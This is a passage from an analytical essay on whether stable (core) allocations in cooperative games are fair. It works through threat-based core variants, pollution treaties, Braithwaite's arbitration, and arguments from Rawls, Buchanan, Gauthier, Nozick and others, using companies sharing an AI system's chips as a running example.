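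The alpha core can be very large. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023), a paper on systems of several interacting agents, uses a worst-case definition of this kind and finds that the core is never empty in the games it studies. A nonempty core is useful for predicting an agreement, but some of the extra allocations are stable only because potential leavers fear what would happen to them if they left.

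### What the threat is worth

With the alpha version, A's new power lowers the worth of every coalition that excludes A. The worth of B and C as a pair falls from 44.4 to 22.2, and the worth of each alone falls from 11.1 to about 5.6.

| Equal holdings | A cannot sabotage | A can halve the others' output |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of B alone, and of C alone | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| Worth of B and C together | 44.4 | 22.2 |
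| Core range for A | 11.1 to 55.6 | 11.1 to 77.8 |
| Core range for B, and for C | 11.1 to 55.6 | 5.6 to 55.6 |
| Shapley value (A, B, C) | (33.3, 33.3, 33.3) | (42.6, 28.7, 28.7) |
| Who blocks (60, 30, 10) | C; B and C | nobody |

The largest share A can receive in a stable division is 100 minus what B and C could make without it, so that share rises from 55.6 to 77.8. The division (60, 30, 10) also becomes stable. It gives C 10, which is less than the 11.1 C could previously have made by leaving but more than the 5.6 it could make now. B and C together receive 40, more than the 22.2 they could make without A. Each party has the same number of chips as before, and A contributes no more to the joint system than it did when C could block this division.

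The core inequalities depend only on how much each coalition is worth, not why. B and C together would also be worth 22.2 if there were no sabotage and A owned about 53 percent of the chips. A could then say that its large share reflects what it brings. Someone who believes people are entitled to the benefits of what they own can accept A's claim when it rests on chips and reject it when it rests on sabotage, but the core allows A up to 77.8 in both cases.

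The Shapley value does not remove the problem. A adds 11.1 if it joins first, 44.4 − 5.6 = 38.9 if it joins second, and 100 − 22.2 = 77.8 if it joins last. Each position occurs in a third of the orders, so A's average is 42.6. But 22.2 of the 77.8 that A adds by joining last is damage it stops doing. A's Shapley value is 9.3 higher than it was without the threat, and A receives the whole increase for leaving the others alone.

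### Which threats are credible

B and C might doubt that A would carry out the sabotage. Suppose it costs A 2, in staff time and legal fees. Once B and C have left, A can keep the 11.1 it makes alone, or spend 2 on harming them and be left with 9.1. If A cares only about its own output, it will not sabotage them. The gamma worth of B and C is therefore 44.4, and (60, 30, 10) is unstable again. The alpha worth is still 22.2, because the alpha formula does not include what the sabotage costs A.

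Some threats survive under gamma. If A sells to the same customers as B and C, damaging their system might bring A an extra 5 in sales. Sabotage would then leave A 3 better off after the cost, so B and C should expect it. In general, a threat survives under gamma when the outsider would want to do the harmful thing anyway once the coalition had left. Such an outsider may only need to describe its plans, without making a threat.

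The original example is a borderline case because sabotage doesn't change A's own payoff. A is therefore indifferent between harming B and C and leaving them alone, so both choices are consistent with equilibrium and the gamma version has no unique value. *Balanced Environmental Games* raises the general question of whether the equilibrium behind the gamma version always exists and is always unique. Chakrabarti and colleagues' definition resolves ties in favour of the departing coalition, which would give B and C 44.4, but a more cautious coalition might not want to rely on an indifferent A leaving it alone.

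A can also make a costly threat credible by committing to it in advance. It could deposit 3 with a third party and agree to lose the money if B and C leave and it doesn't sabotage them. If they then left, A would have 8.1 without sabotage and 9.1 with it, so it would sabotage them. If B and C know about the deposit, they have good reason to stay, and A may never have to pay either the 2 or the 3. Software that automatically degrades service when a member leaves would work the same way, except that it might also trigger by mistake. Reputation can have a similar effect, because if A expects to negotiate with many other partners, spending 2 to punish B and C might pay for itself later.

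However, B and C might first sign a binding contract to leave. If they do so before A has made its deposit, the deposit can no longer deter them, and A has no reason to make it. In the lambda core, another version of the core that Chakrabarti and colleagues describe, the departing coalition commits first. In the games where the nesting result holds, the lambda core lies inside the gamma core, so it contains the fewest allocations. Which divisions of an AI system's output are stable can therefore depend on who commits first, and this has even less to do with fairness than who owns the chips.

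B and C may be unsure what A would do. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (2026) studies coalitions that assign probabilities to the ways outsiders might organise themselves, and derives conditions on those beliefs under which the core is non-empty. A similar calculation works for sabotage. If B and C think that A will halve their output with probability p, and they care only about the average result, their expected worth as a pair is 44.4 − 22.2p, and C's expected worth alone is 11.1 − 5.6p. The division (60, 30, 10) becomes stable when p reaches 0.2, so A doesn't have to convince B and C that it would definitely carry out the threat.

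### The core of a pollution treaty

Chander and Tulkens studied pollution that crosses borders. If a group of countries negotiates its own agreement, pollution from other countries still reaches it, so the group's worth depends on how much the others emit. Chander and Tulkens note that theorists had long disputed what to assume about the other countries. They show that the core of their model is non-empty under the gamma assumption, and they construct an agreement in the core that combines coordinated emission cuts with payments between countries.

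As an example of such an agreement, suppose country P is upwind of Q and R. Cutting emissions by *a* units costs a country a²/2. Each unit cut by any country saves Q and R 2 each in damage, but saves P nothing. Acting separately, Q and R each cut 2 units, because any further cut would cost the country making it more than it saves that country. P cuts nothing. If the three acted together, they would count the full saving of 4 per unit, and each would cut 4 units.

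| | Units cut by P, Q, R | Net benefit to P | Net benefit to Q | Net benefit to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Treaty without payments | 4, 4, 4 | −8 | 16 | 16 |
| Treaty in which Q and R each pay P 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The treaty doubles the total benefit from 12 to 24, but P won't sign without payment because it would lose 8. If Q and R each pay P 4, P breaks even and the agreement is in the gamma core, because no group receives less than it could get by leaving. Q and R could each get 6 alone, a combined 16 with each other, or a combined 8 with P.

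Under the alpha version, Q would have to assume that R would punish it for leaving by no longer cutting emissions, so Q could guarantee itself only 2. But R would lose 2 by doing this, because the extra emissions would harm R too. The gamma version ignores such self-destructive threats, which is one reason it seems a better basis for predicting treaties.

The gamma version includes a different kind of threat, though. It assumes that when Q leaves, P and R also stop cooperating with each other. If they kept cooperating without Q, P would cut 2 units at R's expense and Q would get 10, because it would benefit from their cuts without paying for them. P and R would also have 8 between them, compared with 6 if they split up, so ending what remains of the treaty harms them too. Chander (2003) defends the assumption in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* by supposing that coalitions can merge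 and break up freely and care more about final payoffs than immediate ones. P and R might then accept a temporary loss to bring Q back. That is plausible for some governments, but it requires patience and confidence that Q will return.

Eyckmans and Tulkens apply a payment scheme of this kind to climate change, using the RICE economic model. In their simulations, the scheme gives an allocation in the core, so no country or group of countries would gain by leaving the agreement. This is useful for treaty design because no world government can force countries to stay. Chander and Tulkens describe a core outcome as "strategically stable". Whether the payments are fair is a separate question, since in the example the countries that suffer the pollution pay the country that causes it.

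The payments go in that direction because P may pollute freely if the talks fail. Suppose instead that an earlier law requires P to cut 4 units at its own expense unless Q and R both release it. The same treaty, with cuts of 4 units each, is still the most productive, but P can no longer demand payment for its cuts. In every core allocation, P bears its own cost of 8 and receives nothing.

Now suppose the law requires P to cut 6 units. That would cost P 18, which is 10 more than cutting 4, while the last two units would save Q and R only 8 in total. All three can therefore gain if P pays Q and R to let it cut only 4.

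| What P must cut if there is no treaty | What each country cuts under the treaty | Payments in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 4 units | Q and R pay P between 8 and 16 in total |
| 4 units | 4 units | P neither pays nor receives anything |
| 6 units | 4 units | P pays Q and R between 8 and 10 in total |

The air is equally clean in all three cases, and each agreement is stable relative to its own baseline, which is what happens without an agreement. So we can't tell from stability whether victims should pay polluters or the other way around. That depends on what P has a right to do before the talks begin. The same question would arise among AI developers if one company ran a system whose security failures endangered the others. If nothing obliges it to fix the system, the others may have to pay for the repairs.

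### Braithwaite's two musicians

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite thought that game theory could help settle moral disputes of this kind. In the lecture *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) considers two neighbours, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, who can hear each other through the wall. Each would most like to play while the other is silent, but the worst outcome for Luke is that both play, and for Matthew it is that neither does.

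The numbers below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), multiplied to put both men's payoffs on a common scale and avoid fractions.

| Who plays | Luke | Matthew | Luke's payoff minus Matthew's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| Matthew alone | 15 | 36 | −21 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Comparing the two men's satisfaction requires a strong assumption. Braithwaite assumes that each man would gain equally by switching from the strategy that best protects himself to the one that best restrains his neighbour, while the neighbour keeps to his own safest strategy. A different way of matching their scales would produce a different division of the evenings.

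The arbitration then has two steps. In the first, Braithwaite asks what would happen if each man tried only to do well relative to the other. Luke would play, because the difference in the last column is higher when he plays, whatever Matthew does. Matthew would play too, because that always makes the difference lower. They would end up playing at the same time, with Matthew ahead by 4. In the second step, the arbitrator replaces the noise with evenings on which only one of them plays, but keeps Matthew ahead by 4 on average. If Luke plays alone for a fraction *t* of the evenings and Matthew for the rest,

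22t − 21(1 − t) = −4, so t = 17/43.

Out of every 43 evenings, Luke gets 17 and Matthew gets 26. Each man is about 20.9 better off than if they both played every night, so they share the gain from the agreement equally.

Matthew does better because a breakdown in the talks is less bad for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a threat advantage. It compares three well-known rules for dividing the gains from a bargain, including the one Braithwaite favoured. The advantage remains under all three, since each gives Matthew the larger share when the baseline is both men playing.

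Changing the baseline changes the split, even though the two men's tastes stay the same. If the building has a rule that neither man may play until they agree, silence leaves Luke ahead by 5, so the right-hand side of the equation becomes 5 instead of −4. Then t = 26/43, and the result is exactly reversed, with Luke getting 26 evenings and Matthew 17.

Braithwaite's baseline, in which both men play, is also doubtful as a prediction. If Matthew is playing, Luke prefers silence because he gets 15 instead of 0. If Luke is playing, Matthew also prefers silence, which gives him 8 instead of 4. Neither has a selfish reason to keep playing while the other does, so both playing would not be the outcome under the gamma version. The baseline could still matter if each man was stubborn enough to commit himself to playing, but then Matthew's extra evenings would depend on a threat that he would regret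 carrying out.

### What the baseline should be

John Rawls objected that the arbitration took the existing situation as its starting point without asking whether that situation was morally acceptable. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), he holds that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice, because a conception of justice must rank people's claims by features that do not depend on their ability to intimidate or coerce. How well Matthew can stand the noise affects how much he enjoys an evening, but it is hard to see why it should entitle him to more of Luke's evenings.

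Rawls later rejected political power, wealth and natural endowments, as well as threats, as a basis for political justice, in a passage that Otsuka (2025) quotes in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. On this view, A's ownership of 60 percent of the chips would be as unsuitable a starting point for choosing a society's basic principles as its power to sabotage. Rawls instead measures mutual advantage from an equal division, and this kind of baseline has its own version of the core. Fisher and McClennen (2011) argue in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited* that the agreement that then leads to Rawls's principle is not bargaining by threat advantage either. In their account, rational people who start from equality and cooperate fully would choose the most equal of the efficient arrangements that benefit everyone.

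Most people will probably share Rawls's verdict on threats, but it is harder to explain why it is right. Many legitimate institutions let bargaining power affect the outcome. A union that can strike usually gets better wages than one that can't, and few people think this alone makes the wages unjust. Another difficulty comes from philosophers in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, who see morality as a way of resolving conflicts to everyone's advantage. If that is what morality is for, its terms may have to reflect bargaining power, because otherwise the strong might do better without it. Anyone who thinks morality must both benefit everyone and ignore differences in power has to show how it can do both.

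Rawls can reply that the benefit must be measured from a fair starting point, not from people's actual positions. But this will not persuade someone who thinks the actual starting point is the relevant one. Rawls's principles also regulate the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. Three companies that share an AI system are making a contract within such a structure, and Rawls's objection does not by itself settle which of their bargaining advantages the contract may reflect.

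The economist James Buchanan accepted a baseline formed by power. *The Limits of Liberty* (1975) describes people without laws who divide their efforts between producing goods, taking them from others and guarding what they have. Eventually nobody can gain by changing their own mix, and the resulting shares may be very unequal. Buchanan calls this the natural distribution. Everyone can then gain from an agreement to disarm, since effort spent on theft and defence produces nothing. The agreement turns what each person holds into property rights, possibly after some transfers.

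For the three principals with equal chips, this approach would start from what each has when they work separately and A sabotages the others: 11.1 for A and 5.6 each for B and C. Cooperation raises the total from 22.2 to 100. If they share the gain equally, A receives 37.0 and the others 31.5 each. Without the sabotage, the same rule would have given all three 33.3. B and C each give up about 1.9 to A so that it will stop doing something it arguably had no right to do.

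Buchanan argued that people have to start from where they are, and that someone who expects to do better by going back to conflict will not respect an agreement for long. He did not claim that the natural distribution was just. His argument is a serious reason to consider threats when designing an agreement, but it leaves open whether B and C have any moral duty to keep paying if they find a way to protect themselves. One could say that they consented, but whether such consent makes terms fair is disputed. The approach also rewards preparation for conflict. If threats improve a party's starting position, B and C should acquire the power to sabotage as well. Once all three have it, the advantages cancel out and the division returns to 33.3 each, minus the resources they used to acquire that power.

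David Gauthier tried to avoid this result while keeping the idea of a bargain between self-interested people. His proviso in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) restricts the starting point of the bargain. Nobody may improve their own position through interaction that makes someone else worse off, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. Someone is made worse off if they do worse than they would have in the other party's absence. Without A, B and C could make 11.1 each alone or 44.4 together, so A may not improve its bargaining position by using its power to halve those amounts. Removing that power restores the original game, in which the three principals have identical positions and each therefore gets a third.

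Gauthier also has to explain why A should accept the proviso. Rawls does not face quite the same difficulty because, as Gauthier (1988) points out in *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, he had disowned his earlier claim that the theory of justice was part of the theory of rational choice. Gauthier still wanted to derive morality from rational choice, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that a distinctive feature of his theory is the attempt to show that rational agents will act morally. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier answers that coerced agreements don't last. People who agree to pay only because someone is harming them have no reason to keep paying once the harm stops, so a rational person would not expect them to comply voluntarily.

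Gauthier's argument is persuasive if A gives up its power to sabotage as part of the agreement. If A keeps that power and could use it again, B and C have a good reason to keep paying. Gauthier can say that they would not be complying willingly, but A may not care as long as it is paid on time. The argument therefore seems weakest against parties whose threats are permanent and credible, and those threats have the greatest effect on what is stable.

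What counts as taking advantage of someone can also be unclear. Q and R would be better off if P did not exist, since P's pollution would disappear. But P does not pollute to gain from them, and it would save just as much money if nobody lived downwind. On one reading of the proviso, P is responsible for the damage before any treaty talks begin. On another, P violates the proviso only if it increases its emissions to get a larger payment. These readings give different baselines, and so different answers about who should pay for the cuts.

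The proviso permits many other inequalities. If A really owns 60 percent of the chips and simply refuses to share them, B and C are no worse off than they would be without A, and A can still insist on at least 36. The landless workers in Coles and Hammond's farming economy are a harder case. If the landowners had never existed, the workers could have farmed the land themselves, so the owners seem to have made them worse off by excluding them. The owners can't justify this simply by saying that people may keep others off their own land, because Gauthier meant the proviso to help establish who owns what.

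## Arguments that a stable allocation is fair

Someone who accepts that the core depends on holdings and threats may still think stability shows that an allocation is fair. The four main arguments for this view appeal to complaints, consent, subsidies and durability. Each needs a moral premise, which is easy to overlook because it can sound like part of the definition of the core.

### No group has a complaint

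If A and B could produce 81 together and a division gives them only 70, they seem to have a grievance. No group is in this position under a core allocation, so it may seem that nobody has anything to complain about:

1. A group has a complaint if it could make all its members better off by acting alone.
2. Under a core allocation, no group could do this.
3. So nobody has a complaint about a core allocation, and the allocation is fair.

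The conclusion doesn't follow, because a group that can't do better alone may have some other complaint. The argument also needs the premise that being able to do better alone is the only ground for complaint, which is a substantial moral claim.

The division (84, 9, 7) shows why the claim is doubtful. In the original computing example, it gives A 48 of the gain from cooperation, C 6 and B nothing, although B has three times as many chips as C and the joint output would fall by 51 without it. B can reasonably ask why it is the only principal that gains nothing, but it can't get more by leaving. It would still have 9 on its own. B and C could make 16 together, which they already receive, and A has no reason to join either of them. B stays because it has no better option, and it may still think the terms are unfair.

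If being unable to leave meant having no complaint, people could remove every complaint by preventing anyone from leaving. Suppose a charter makes any departing principal forfeit its chips. Every division of the 100 is then in the core, even one that gives A everything, yet it would be very strange to say that B and C have no complaint about that division.

An outside offer can also make a stable allocation unstable. Suppose the principals have settled on (60, 30, 10), and another company then offers C 12 for the use of its chips. C now has a reason to leave, although A and B are treating it exactly as they did before. If 10 was a fair payment before the offer, anyone who calls it unfair now has to explain why the offer made it so.

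A defender can reply that complaints need a benchmark, and that what a group could do alone is the only one that requires nothing from other people. When A and B object to receiving 70, they are asking to be left alone with their own chips, whereas B's objection to (84, 9, 7) is a request for some of A's share. This reply has some merit. Individual rationality is the condition that no party does worse than it would without an agreement. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes it as desirable both in a prediction and in a recommendation to the parties. The condition is hard to fault as a minimum requirement for a voluntary agreement between people with legitimate holdings.

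But the reply assumes that A already has the 84. A could produce 36 without the others, and the remaining 48 exists only because they cooperate. B is asking for a share of a gain that it helped to create. This would take something from A only if the gain already belonged to A, and being in the core doesn't establish that, since (36, 51, 13), which gives A none of the gain, is also in the core.

### Everyone was free to leave

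The argument from consent doesn't claim that nobody has reason to complain. It relies on the fact that people stayed:

1. Under a core allocation, any group that was free to leave had no better option, so its members stayed.
2. People who stay when they are free to leave have agreed to the terms.
3. Terms that people have agreed to are fair.
4. So a core allocation among people who are free to leave is fair.

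The best-known philosophical model of free exit is in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick asks the reader to imagine a world whose inhabitants can move to any other world they can imagine, and the inhabitants of that world have the same right. He calls a world that everyone is free to leave in this way an association. A stable association cannot have an absolute monarch, because the subjects would all move to one without the monarch. More generally, no group in a stable association would do better in an association of its own, and Nozick notes that this condition is related to the core.

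Competition between associations then sets the terms of membership. An association will admit a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much as they give up. If it offers the newcomer less than its members would gain, another association can offer more, and any number of associations can bid. Nozick concludes, by an argument he describes as intuitive, that everyone in a stable association receives their marginal contribution, which is what the other members gain by including them.

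This result can't apply to the computing example, because the marginal contributions of A, B and C (84, 51 and 19) add up to 154 and there is only 100 to share. The three principals also don't have an endless supply of rival consortia bidding for them. Nozick saw a related problem in communities whose total payoff grows with the square of their membership and is shared equally among members. People will keep leaving for larger communities, and no finite one will be stable.

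Nozick lists other ways in which the actual world differs from the model. People can't create the companions they want. Communities affect one another, so they need ways to defend themselves and settle disputes. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money, and some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Companies deciding whether to leave a shared AI project could face all these problems. There may be only two or three possible partners, moving data and staff takes months, and a partner may know more than it reveals about what others would offer.

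Even in Nozick's imaginary version, being free to leave doesn't guarantee good terms. Someone could imagine people who want above all to live in that person's world, even as "abject slaves", and they would never leave. Nozick excludes such cases by restricting what people may be imagined to want. He also accepts that the inhabitants of some worlds might unanimously favour a "quite atrocious" principle of distribution.

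The parties might also unanimously favour equal division, and then everyone would receive an equal share instead of their marginal contribution. People can therefore consent to an allocation outside the core. If A knows that it could have 36 by leaving and willingly signs a contract for 33.3, its consent supports that contract as much as it would support any other. But if a government imposes (60, 30, 10), nobody has consented to that allocation, even though it is in the core. If consent is what makes terms fair, we need to know what people agreed to, and we can't learn that by calculating the core.

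The argument's moral premise is that agreed terms are fair. The economist Amartya Sen questioned this in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), while discussing theories that measure the gains from a bargain against what would happen without one. Workers facing unemployment may accept terrible wages and conditions because they would starve otherwise. Sen argued that their acceptance does not make the result desirable. Even if the two sides split the gains evenly, one could still say that the employers exploited the workers, who had little bargaining power.

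Nozick would reply that such workers may be acting voluntarily. In his view, limits on a person's options don't make a choice involuntary if they come from facts of nature or from other people acting within their rights. He imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry and agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last man and the last woman can choose only between each other and staying single. Each would have preferred any of the others, but Nozick says they marry voluntarily. He says the same of a worker who must work or starve, provided that everyone whose choices led to this situation acted voluntarily and within their rights.

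This is a good defence of the marriage case, because nobody has a right to marry a particular person. In the case of work, however, it makes consent depend on property rights. The landless labourers in Coles and Hammond's farming economy would be accepting a wage voluntarily only if the owners had a right to all the land. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that defining freedom in terms of rights leads to the absurd conclusion that a criminal whose imprisonment is justified is not forced to be in prison.

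Nozick's critics face a similar difficulty. Thomas Scanlon holds that moral rules are those that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement, and he counts an agreement as forced if some parties had to accept it from a weak bargaining position. De Jasay (1996) points out in *Justice as Something Else* that this requires roughly equal bargaining power from the start, which is why the resulting agreement favours equality. He concludes that Scanlon's test works only if the initial conditions are already just. Nozick's argument from consent has the same limitation, since he has to know who has a right to what before he can say which agreements are voluntary. Both sides need a separate account of a fair starting point, because the fact that people agreed doesn't provide one.

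One could defend desperate bargains on more practical grounds. Basu (2003) argues from respect for personal liberty that people should be allowed to enter labour contracts that rich countries would outlaw. If a worker's only alternative is hunger, banning the contract could easily leave the worker worse off. That is a serious reason to permit some bad bargains, but it doesn't make them fair. It is consistent to think that the law should allow a contract and that the employer should have offered more.

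In bonded labour, as *Global Labor Standards* (2005) explains, a worker receives a payment in advance, usually from a large landlord, and promises to repay it by working for negligible wages, sometimes for a lifetime. Many economists who believe in free contract still support bans on such agreements. Whatever the worker agreed to at the start, staying for the next twenty years isn't further evidence of consent, because the contract removed the option to leave. Principals who sign away their right to withdraw their chips from a joint AI system would be in a milder version of the same position.

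### No group subsidises another

The argument from subsidies is usually about costs:

1. A group that pays more than it would cost to serve that group alone is subsidising the others.
2. It is unfair to make a group subsidise others.
3. So a division of costs is unfair if it charges any group more than its stand-alone cost.

If this argument works, it shows that allocations outside the core are unfair, but not that every core allocation is fair. The economist Gerald Faulhaber gave the stand-alone test, familiar from the Tennessee dams, its modern form in *Cross-Subsidization* (1975), a paper on the prices charged by public enterprises. Regulators can use the test as a standard of fairness even if a monopoly's customers, like the purposes of the dams, have no way to leave.

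Suppose three companies, X, Y and Z, need a cable to the same telephone exchange. They are 1, 3 and 6 kilometres away along a single road, and any contractor will lay a cable for 1 million dollars per kilometre. One 6-kilometre cable can serve all three for 6 million. X could have its own cable for 1 million, X and Y could share one for 3 million, and any group that includes Z would have to pay 6 million.

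| How the companies might divide the cost | X pays | Y pays | Z pays | Does any group pay more than its stand-alone cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes: X alone, and X and Y together |
| Each company pays for the stretch beyond the previous one | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| The users of each stretch share its cost equally | 0.33 | 1.33 | 4.33 | No |
| Z pays for everything | 0 | 0 | 6 | No |

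X has a strong objection to equal division. It would pay 2 million for something that costs 1 million, and the extra money would go towards a stretch of cable it will never use. The objection doesn't depend on X being rich, powerful or lucky, because any company in the same place could hire the same contractor at the same price. The stand-alone test is most persuasive in cases like this.

Even here, very different divisions of the cost pass the test. Z would need 6 million dollars' worth of cable even without the other two, so it can pay for everything without exceeding its stand-alone cost. X and Y would then use the cable for free. Z could fairly say that they should contribute something, but that claim relies on another principle, such as splitting the cost of each stretch among those who use it.

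Hervé Moulin's research on cost sharing helps explain why open access to the technology matters. Suppose two farms draw water from a well that neither owns. Either farm could pump what it needs for 2 if the other stayed away, but when both pump, the water level falls and the total cost is 6. If one farm insisted on paying only 2, the other would have to pay 4 for the same amount of water. No division of 6 keeps both farms at or below their stand-alone cost of 2, so the core is empty. In problems like this, Moulin reverses the test and treats the stand-alone cost as the least that each user should pay, which still gives sensible limits. Under the reversed test, the farms have equal access to the well, and neither is entitled to act as if the other weren't there.

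Ownership weakens the argument considerably. In the cable example, suppose X owns the land the cable would cross. Without X's permission, Y and Z would need a detour costing an extra 4 million, so their stand-alone cost as a pair rises from 6 million to 10 million. X can demand up to 4 million for its permission. If X receives that much while Y pays 3 million and Z pays 7 million, no group exceeds its stand-alone cost. The test therefore finds no subsidy, even though Y and Z together pay 10 million for a cable that cost 6 million to lay.

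X could argue that its permission is a contribution, since the cable would cost more without it. If X bought the land at a fair price, perhaps it deserves some return. But if X got the land through a corrupt sale, its 4 million is hard to distinguish from a toll, and the calculation is the same in both cases. The three AI principals' claims to what they could produce alone depend on ownership of chips in the same way. A's 36 reflects both technology that is open to everyone and the 60 percent of the chips that A owns. The argument that A shouldn't have to subsidise the others is therefore only as strong as A's claim to those chips.

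Subsidies can also be fair when no one owns anything scarce. Suppose 90 healthy people will each need medical care costing 1 this year, and 10 people with a chronic illness will each need care costing 11. The total is 200, so an equal premium would be 2. The healthy would pay 180 in total but could cover themselves for 90, so the equal premium fails the stand-alone test. The only charges that pass are 1 for each healthy person and 11 for each sick one. Anyone who supports public health insurance will probably think the equal premium is fairer, even though the healthy subsidize the sick. They can accept the calculation and reject the premise that subsidies are unfair.

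### The arrangement has lasted

Durability can seem to be evidence of fairness because people tend to resist arrangements they find unjust:

1. Core allocations tend to last, because no group gains by leaving.
2. An arrangement that lasts must have the acceptance of the people who live under it.
3. An arrangement that people accept in this way is probably fair.
4. So core allocations are probably fair.

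The first two steps undermine each other. If an allocation lasts because no group would gain by leaving, its survival doesn't show that anyone approves of it. Lasting is better evidence of approval when some group would gain by leaving and stays anyway. If A keeps renewing an equal division that it could block, it may well believe that equal division is right, unless the expense or disruption of moving explains its behaviour. If B keeps accepting 9 under (84, 9, 7) when it would also get 9 by leaving, we learn almost nothing about what B thinks of the terms. So durability is weakest as evidence of fairness when an allocation is in the core.

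Rawls made a similar distinction between kinds of stability. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he describes a modus vivendi, an arrangement that holds because each side finds it advantageous given the present balance of forces. Two hostile states, for example, may keep a treaty for years, but either would pursue its aims at the other's expense if circumstances changed. Rawls also cites Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that rulers should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so each accepted toleration only while it was too weak to impose its own faith.

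Rawls contrasts this with what he later called stability for the right reasons. Citizens who support an arrangement for moral reasons will continue to support it if their side becomes stronger. This suggests asking whether the parties would keep the arrangement if the balance of power changed, which the core does not test. Suppose A, B and C each hold a third of the chips and share the output equally. A's share of the chips then rises to 60 percent, while B's falls to 30 percent and C's to 10. If A continues to accept a third of the output because it thinks equal division is fair, the arrangement is stable for the right reasons, although it is no longer in the core. If A immediately demands new terms, the original agreement was a modus vivendi despite being in the core at the time.

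Stability in Rawls's sense doesn't show that a society is just either. He first argues that certain principles are just, and then asks whether a society governed by them could win its citizens' lasting support. An unjust society might also win sincere support, especially if it controls education.

A more promising defence of durability is that a modus vivendi can turn into something better. Rawls thought that people who first tolerate one another out of necessity may gradually come to value toleration for itself. Companies that share an AI system because none can afford its own might similarly develop trust and a shared sense of what is fair. Lasting arrangements also let people make plans, which is valuable in its own right. But whether trust has developed in a particular case has to be judged from how the parties behave, especially when one of them could take advantage of the others.

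Long acceptance can also have much worse causes. Serfdom lasted for centuries in parts of Europe. People may stay because they don't know about the alternatives or have learned not to want what they can't have. Nozick could stipulate that his model contained no contented slaves, but anyone who uses durability as evidence about an actual society has to find out whether people could have known about and wanted something better.

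### People who bring nothing to the agreement

Each of the four arguments is hard to accept when some people have nothing to offer the others. Suppose D needs 5 to survive, but the other principals can produce just as much without D. Like C with no chips, D then gets nothing in any core allocation. No group could do better by leaving, D's staying would count as consent, nobody would subsidise D, and the arrangement might last indefinitely. Most people would still think the allocation was very unfair.

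The philosopher Allen Buchanan developed an objection of this kind in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). If justice is a matter of reciprocity, only people who can contribute to cooperation have claims of justice. Buchanan contrasted this with views that base people's claims on their needs, or on capacities other than the ability to benefit or harm others. Philosophers now usually call this the vulnerability objection and direct it at theories of justice as mutual advantage, which hold that just rules are the ones self-interested people would accept for their common benefit.

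Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, defines vulnerability more precisely. Almost everyone can contribute something, but the people at risk are those who contribute less than they need to live on, so including them leaves less for the others. People can also be vulnerable because they pose no threat, since nobody has a selfish reason to give them a share in return for not causing harm. A country with no chips, no useful data and no way to disrupt anyone else's AI system would be vulnerable in both ways.

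Some defenders of mutual advantage accept that justice doesn't extend to such people, but deny that this leaves them unprotected. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, finds this view in David Hume. Hume imagined rational creatures too weak ever to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us and they could have no property. On Sugden's reading, duties of humanity differ from duties of justice in the feelings that produce them, but can be just as strict. A father's duty to care for his children is as binding as a duty to repay a debt, and British parishes in Hume's time had a legal duty to support the destitute from local property taxes.

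This reply may successfully defend the theory of justice, but it doesn't help show that stable allocations are morally acceptable. If the others have a strict duty to give D 5, an allocation that gives D nothing is wrong, whether we call it unjust or inhumane. In either case, we would need something other than the core to determine what they owe D.

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Vanderschraaf (2011) argues that the objection wrongly assumes that only contributors can receive the benefits of justice. Eriksson describes a model from Vanderschraaf's later book *Strategic Justice* (2019) that is meant to show how self-interested people could share with the vulnerable. People meet repeatedly in pairs, and chance decides their roles. A provider produces a good and decides how much to offer the other person. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good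 for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so a greedy provider could keep everything.

Sharing can still be in everyone's interest, because today's provider may be inactive tomorrow. The rule is to offer half to anyone who has followed the rule, offer nothing to anyone who has broken it, and reject all offers from rule-breakers. A provider who refuses to share with an inactive person therefore loses out in later rounds. Eriksson reports that people who are inactive more than 29.29 percent of the time gain from universal sharing, even if every recipient they meet as providers is inactive. One way to get this figure is to assume that the benefit of a share is its square root, so half the good gives a benefit of √0.5, or about 0.707. Someone who always has half then averages 0.707, while someone who keeps the whole good when providing but gets nothing while inactive, a fraction p of the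 time, averages 1 − p. Sharing is better when p is more than 0.293.

The model explains well why people who expect to be ill or old would support a system that looks after them. Eriksson objects that it doesn't protect people whom others can easily identify as permanently unable to contribute. The contributors would do better with a rule that shares with everyone except those people. For example, if nine contributors produce 90 and share it with a tenth person who can never contribute, each gets 9. If they exclude that person, each gets 10.

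In Vanderschraaf's model, no individual gains by breaking the rule alone, because the others would punish the offender. But the core also requires that no group can gain by acting together. The nine contributors could agree to exclude the tenth person and to stop punishing one another for it, and all nine would gain. Sharing with the tenth person can therefore be a stable convention among individuals acting separately and still be outside the core. Sugden also concludes that a convention of helping people who can't contribute isn't mutually advantageous, and that it creates duties of humanity, not of justice.

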